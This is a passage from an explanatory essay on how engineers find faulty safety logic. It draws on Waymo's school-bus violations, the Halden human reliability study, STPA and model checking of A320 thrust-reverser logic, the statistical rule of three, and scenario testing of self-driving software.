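The NTSB's investigation was still open in November 2026. The board initially expected it to take 12 to 14 months (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), which would mean it ends in early 2027. The NTSB cannot order Waymo to do anything, but its final report should establish a probable cause and may explain what the remote worker saw.

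### Better than human drivers?

Waymo maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Many human drivers pass stopped buses. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and Austin's police say they have issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses. Waymo also says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week nationwide and have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers.

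The crash figure covers all driving, so it is weak evidence of how Waymo's cars behave around stopped buses. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. If the 7,000 citations cover the same months as Waymo's 24, Waymo's cars committed about one violation in 290. In that case, they did better than average only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo could calculate its own rate. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses before it decided on the recall, but the company has not released the comparison.

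The district's police point out that about 98% of people cited in the first half of the school year did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received two dozen. This comparison of driving skill is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet drives far more than any one person and has many more chances to offend. It is a better comparison of learning, because Waymo can correct every car at once and, after its first 19 violations, had more information than any ticketed driver.

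### Keeping the cars away from buses

In its November letter, the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused to stop.

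The restriction would have been a structural fix for those hours. Cars kept off the road could not have passed a bus, so nobody would have needed to know first whether the fault was a bad prediction, a misread light, a remote worker's mistake or something not yet found. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Waymo was gambling with children's lives by carrying on, and had no right to do so.

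The district's letter asked for a restriction of more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, though Cummings called the request easy to meet because it would take about 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. The restriction would also have sent some passengers to human drivers, who pass stopped buses too. If Waymo's cars were better than people at stopping for buses, keeping them off the road could have led to more violations. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the comparison that Waymo has not released, and the district could not check it.

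Waymo has been willing to limit its service over other faults before it had a final fix. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and deal with the causes. According to its recall report to NHTSA, it began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. In a recall of 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads, it told NHTSA it had made operational changes as an interim remedy. These faults were different from the school bus problem, so they are poor evidence on whether the school bus update should have covered more cases.

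Freeways are easier to give up, since a taxi can usually take another road. A similar restriction might have worked in Austin. School buses follow set routes and timetables, so with the district's help Waymo could have kept its cars off the streets where a bus was due and kept operating elsewhere in the city. Buses run late and routes change, so the cars would still have met some buses, but far fewer, while the engineers looked for the other causes.

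## Reviewing safety logic in advance and learning from events

Waymo's engineers found their school bus fault after cars had driven past the buses. The faults at Copenhagen, Congonhas and Tyler also came to light only after something had gone wrong. Engineers can look for a wrong behavioural assumption earlier by estimating how often operators will make mistakes, designing a plant to need no operator for a fixed time, or searching the logic for actions that would defeat it. The evidence on how well these methods work is patchy.

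### Estimating operator error

*Human reliability analysis* (HRA) estimates the probability that people will fail at a particular task. Nuclear plants use it in their risk assessments, whereas the FAA's 1988 guidance for aircraft considered such estimates infeasible. The analyst first defines the failure exactly, for example that the crew do not start emergency cooling before the steam generators boil dry. The next step is to break the task down and look at what makes it easier or harder, such as the displays, the training and the time available. Many methods separate working out what is wrong from carrying out the response:

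P(failure) ≈ P(diagnosis fails) + P(execution fails)

Suppose a method starts with a 1% chance of a diagnosis error, doubles it for stress and multiplies it by five for confusing instruments. The result is 10%, and adding a 0.1% chance of an execution error barely changes the total. An analyst who assumes the diagnosis is correct counts only the 0.1%, so their estimate is about 100 times lower.

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2014, compared such predictions with real crews' performance. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with accidents in a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how the crews would perform. Each type of accident had an ordinary version and a complicated one.

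In one accident, a tube ruptured in a steam generator. All 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in the ordinary version, but 7 failed when some radiation readings were also missing. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply. All ten crews with usable results started emergency cooling in time in the ordinary version. In the complicated version, two of the three water level gauges read wrongly, so the display never showed the level at which the procedure required crews to act. Seven of the ten crews acted too late, and two of the three that acted in time were responding to high pressure and had not recognised the low water level. These results support the NTSB's criticism that Boeing tested the response to MCAS without the false readings and alerts that would accompany it.

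Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the analysts' predictions typically differed by a factor of about 10 for the water supply accident and about 100 for the ruptured tube. Many predictions were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team gave a 2.5% chance of failure for a task that every crew failed, because it assumed that crews would understand the situation once they opened the right procedure. But most teams were too pessimistic about recovery. Every crew that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged.

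Taken together, the predictions mostly ranked the tasks in the right order. But no method gave consistently cautious estimates, which is a problem for regulators who treat a particular method as a safe upper limit. Some teams also correctly identified what would make a task hard but didn't account for it in their probability estimates. HRA is probably more useful for finding what could confuse a crew than for calculating how often it will.

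The NRC also ran a follow-up at a US plant with four crews and nine teams of analysts. The analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their predictions were somewhat better and less scattered, but teams using the same method still disagreed, and some teams reached similar probabilities for different reasons.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators also use a simpler approach that doesn't involve probabilities. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) expects a plant's automatic safety systems to cope for about 30 minutes before anyone has to act. This period starts when the plant signals to the operators that it needs protection. Operators may help during that time, but they should not be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly.

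ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand what is happening. Designers must therefore provide large enough automatic systems, such as a tank with enough cooling water. The rule allows exceptions for simple tasks, such as stopping a crane, because a driver already at the controls can react much sooner.

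The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set out when designers could rely on an operator and when they had to automate. Its successor, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, which the society reaffirmed in 2024, also covers how plants should validate and track the operator response times they assume.

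A fixed time is a structural fix for the first half hour, but afterwards the design still relies on an assumption about what people will do. Time alone may not be enough. Most crews in the Halden study missed the need for emergency cooling because of the faulty gauges, even though the researchers judged that they had adequate time to start it if they noticed. Aircraft designers cannot give a pilot 30 minutes to abandon a landing, but they can adopt the principle that the less time a person has, the more the machine should be able to do alone. The guidance behind the 737 MAX allowed nearly the opposite by letting Boeing assume that pilots would act immediately.

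### Four questions about a stow command

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that Leveson developed after her work on the Therac-25, looks for dangerous commands instead of failed parts. Analysts first list the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command, they then ask the four questions in the *STPA Handbook*. Here they are for the command that closes an A320's thrust reverser:

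| Could it be dangerous if the computer... | Example | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| does not give the command? | The doors are open, the lever is forward and the aircraft is leaving the ground | Copenhagen, left engine |
| gives the command? | The pilot is relying on reverse thrust to stop on a slippery runway | None described here |
| gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order? | One reverser closes well before the other, and the engines pull unevenly | Copenhagen, both engines |
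| stops it too soon or continues it too long? | The doors are still moving when the ground signal disappears | Cranbrook, where hydraulic pressure stopped at lift-off |

Analysts using STPA cannot dismiss a danger just because the manual forbids the manoeuvre. According to the *STPA Handbook*, they consider the worst case, do not assume that people will obey, and keep a dangerous command on the list even if a safeguard already exists. That alone would have ruled out the reasoning behind the design standards in force before the Cranbrook accident, which left out go-arounds after selecting reverse thrust because pilots were not supposed to attempt them.

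Analysts can find the situations in which a command is dangerous by listing every combination of the relevant conditions, as the slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe. For the reverser, three yes-or-no conditions (wheels on the ground, lever forward, doors open) give eight combinations. When the aircraft is in the air with the lever forward and the doors open, for example, the computer must close the doors.

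STPA would almost certainly have revealed that an aircraft might take off with a reverser open, but Airbus already knew that and had added the latch to prevent it. To find the problem with the bounce, an analyst would have had to ask the same questions about the latch and notice that it needs a ground signal at the moment the lever moves. The analyst would also have had to treat the wheels separately, because a single "wheels on the ground" condition would hide any difference between them. FlightGlobal reports that at Copenhagen the right main gear lost its ground signal about a second after the left, which gave the right reverser time to start closing.

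The worked example above benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to pick the right conditions after reading the accident report. The handbook describes its four questions as provably complete, but they cover only the ways a command can be unsafe, and analysts still have to think of the circumstances. A fair test would give the 1988 design to engineers who did not know about the Copenhagen event, then count how many thought of the bounce and how many harmless possibilities they also raised.

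In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, 21 students analysed train doors, an aircraft collision avoidance system and anti-lock brakes. They used STPA and two older methods, *fault tree analysis*, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and *failure mode and effects analysis*, which works forwards from each part that could fail. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took novices longer. The students found all three methods about equally easy to use. These results are encouraging, but a wider range of requirements may not prevent more accidents, and experienced engineers might get different results.

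Another comparison applied STPA to a textbook example from an aerospace safety standard. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor warned against generalising too far from this comparison but agreed that the traditional methods need improvement. Unlike the Halden study of HRA, neither comparison checked the analysts' findings against later events.

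### Trying every order of events

In *formal checking*, a computer does some of the searching. Engineers write a simplified model of the logic and state a property that must always hold, such as "the doors never stay open in flight with the lever forward". A program called a model checker tries every sequence of events the model allows and reports any that break the property. To include the operator, engineers add a model of the operator's task.

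Suppose a pilot selects reverse thrust, and the aircraft bounces, touches the runway again and then takes off. The pilot may push the lever forward at any of four points.

| Lever moves forward | Ground signal at that moment | Result under the A320's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bounce | Yes | Computer holds the command and the doors close |
| During the bounce | No | Doors start to close at the next touch, but stop if it is too short |
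| After the second touch | Yes | Computer holds the command and the doors close |
| After the final lift-off | No | Doors stay open |

The logic can fail in two of the four cases. A model checker would find both in moments, and could also check thousands of longer sequences that nobody would work through by hand. It would find the Therac-25's counter fault just as easily, because it checks the 256th pass as well as the first.

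But the result depends on the model of the pilot. If the modelled pilot always follows the manual, the lever never moves forward after reverse and the design passes the check. Engineers therefore need to let the simulated person skip steps, repeat them or do them in the wrong order, and some tools generate such errors automatically. Each addition makes the search larger. Thirty yes-or-no conditions already have more than a billion combinations, so engineers simplify the model and may leave out a detail that matters. At Copenhagen, the details that mattered included the tiny delays between the signals to the two engines.

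### Recording assumptions and counting violations

A review before release can miss an assumption or judge it wrongly, so the *STPA Handbook* also recommends checking assumptions while the system is in use. For each one, the maker records how and when to check it, and what to do if it proves false. A record for reverse thrust might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Pilots who select reverse thrust stay on the runway |
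| How to check | Search recorded flight data for levers that move forward at high speed after reverse |
| When to check | Every year, and after any change to the landing procedure or the software |
| If it is false | Test the stow logic with the lever moving at every point in a bounce |

Some assumptions can become false only after a particular change, such as busier airspace, so makers can check them when that change occurs rather than continuously.

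Such records might have revealed the problems at Überlingen before the collision. According to the handbook, the safety of the airspace depended on two controllers being on duty, on pilots following TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, and on the airline training them to do so. The Swiss control centre had for some time left only one controller on duty at night, and the airline had long not provided the training. Checking the night rota would have revealed the staffing problem. The handbook says nobody had checked whether pilots followed TCAS in a conflict, although the near-collision at Yaizu 17 months earlier had shown that some did not.

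Another assumption in the handbook is that pilots will use the traffic-only mode of TCAS, which shows traffic advisories but no resolution advisories, only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. EUROCONTROL's radar study found about 50 aircraft a day in that mode. Sorting them by phase of flight would show how many were using it outside those phases.

Counting violations helps only if somebody acts on the result. The handbook cautions that organisations tend to explain away uncomfortable warnings. It suggests agreeing on the response before the assumption fails, and having people outside the project do the checking, because they have less to lose from bad news.

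### What a clean record proves

Suppose an event has probability p on each use, and n independent uses pass without one. The chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n uses pass without an event, one can be 95% confident that the event rate is below about 3/n.

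To show that a deviation occurs less than once in a million uses, a maker would therefore need three million uses without one. At 100 simulated landings a day, that would take 82 years. With a trial of only 10,000 landings, the maker would have a 99% chance of missing a deviation that occurs once in a million, and could conclude only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. Records from normal operation are the only practical source of data on that many uses, which is why Airbus had to search millions of flights.

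Even a large fleet may not have flown enough to show that its safety logic is reliable. If pilots go around after selecting reverse once in a million flights, and an accident must happen less than once in a billion flights, the logic can fail in at most one such go-around in 1,000. Before Copenhagen, the affected A320s had probably made about 95 such go-arounds. With no known failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, some 30 times too high, so the fleet's record could not have shown that the logic was safe enough.

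The rule also works only if the trials resemble later use and somebody would notice an event. Neither condition held for fast editing in AECL's 2,700 hours of Therac-25 use.

### Testing learned controllers

Learned controllers often have no explicit rule that engineers can check with the four STPA questions, so engineers rely more on *scenario testing*. They describe a situation by its main features, vary these in simulation or on a test track, and look for failures. For a stopped school bus, the features might be the type of bus, the road layout, the lighting, the behaviour of other cars and the position of children. Five features with four values each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. Those tests may still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. They would also miss the wrong answer that Waymo's remote worker gave in January 2026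 unless engineers had included the worker as a feature.

Software can generate more test variations than people can think of, and Jha and colleagues used it this way in 2025 to vary their kitchens. Such tests are good at exposing programs whose training was too narrow. But a generator varies only what it was built to vary, so one that varies kitchens will never produce a partner who dislikes onions.

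Earlier testing may count for less after each software update. Waymo's trouble with buses began with a new release, so the success of earlier versions was weak evidence that the new one was safe. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week and receives new software every four weeks. Even if no car passes a bus illegally in that time, the rule of three shows only that the rate of illegal passes is below one in 4,000, and the count starts again with the next release. Makers can reduce the problem by rerunning a fixed set of old scenarios, including every known failure, before each release. They can also argue that an update leaves some behaviour unchanged, though this is harder to show for a network that engineers have retrained as a whole.

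ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Makers who follow it consider the limits of their sensors and software, and also *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, such as a driver trusting the system too much and looking away. They classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown.

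This is a clear improvement on assuming that drivers follow the manual, but it is hard to decide what counts as foreseeable. The standard excludes deliberate abuse, which might include wedging an orange into the steering wheel. Nudging the wheel when a reminder is due is harder to exclude now that the IIHS has recorded drivers learning to do it. A maker should add such behaviour to its tests as soon as it appears, because a list of misuse fixed at launch will miss whatever drivers learn afterwards.

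### The case for fixing things after events

Experts' poor predictions about the Halden crews may be a reason to wait for real events and fix what they reveal. Aviation has relied heavily on this approach, and flying has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that the risk of death for airline passengers fell 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

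Events show which deviations people actually make, whereas an advance review identifies many that may never happen. Changing the logic to handle all of them would add complexity and probably new faults. People can also learn from events that are not disasters. Nobody was hurt at Copenhagen, but the incident led Airbus to review its other aircraft and investigators to propose a new certification rule.

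The fall in the accident rate does not prove that fixes made after events caused it. Engines, navigation, weather forecasting and simulators also improved over those 50 years, and regulators required more analysis before an aircraft entered service. Learning from events also means that people can die before a problem is fixed, as 42 did at Cranbrook. The warning that might have saved the aircraft at Congonhas was still optional even after earlier overruns.

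Other fields often lack the conditions that make learning from events work in aviation. Airliners carry flight recorders, independent boards investigate serious incidents, and the results are usually public. Tesla, by contrast, mostly receives automatic data from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and school buses without cameras will not record a Waymo car that passes them. If nobody notices harmless deviations, the first known event is more likely to injure someone.

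Rapid change also makes it less useful to fix faults after accidents. Suppose a fleet has 30 million uses a year and a fault that causes an accident once in 100 million uses. If the design stays the same for decades, an accident happens about every three years, and fixing the fault prevents all the later ones. If instead each four-weekly software release removes the old fault and introduces an equally dangerous one, any one release has only about a 2% chance of causing an accident before it is replaced. Accidents are just as frequent, but fixing the fault responsible prevents almost nothing, because the next release would have removed it anyway.

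This is an extreme case, because real releases keep many of the old faults. Fast updates also have a considerable advantage, since a company that makes them can fix a known fault long before an airline could. Waymo changed its whole fleet in under two weeks, while Europe took more than 13 years after Überlingen to require the corrected TCAS software on all larger aircraft. But a company that updates this quickly may never run one version long enough to learn its faults from events, so it needs to do more of its testing before each release.
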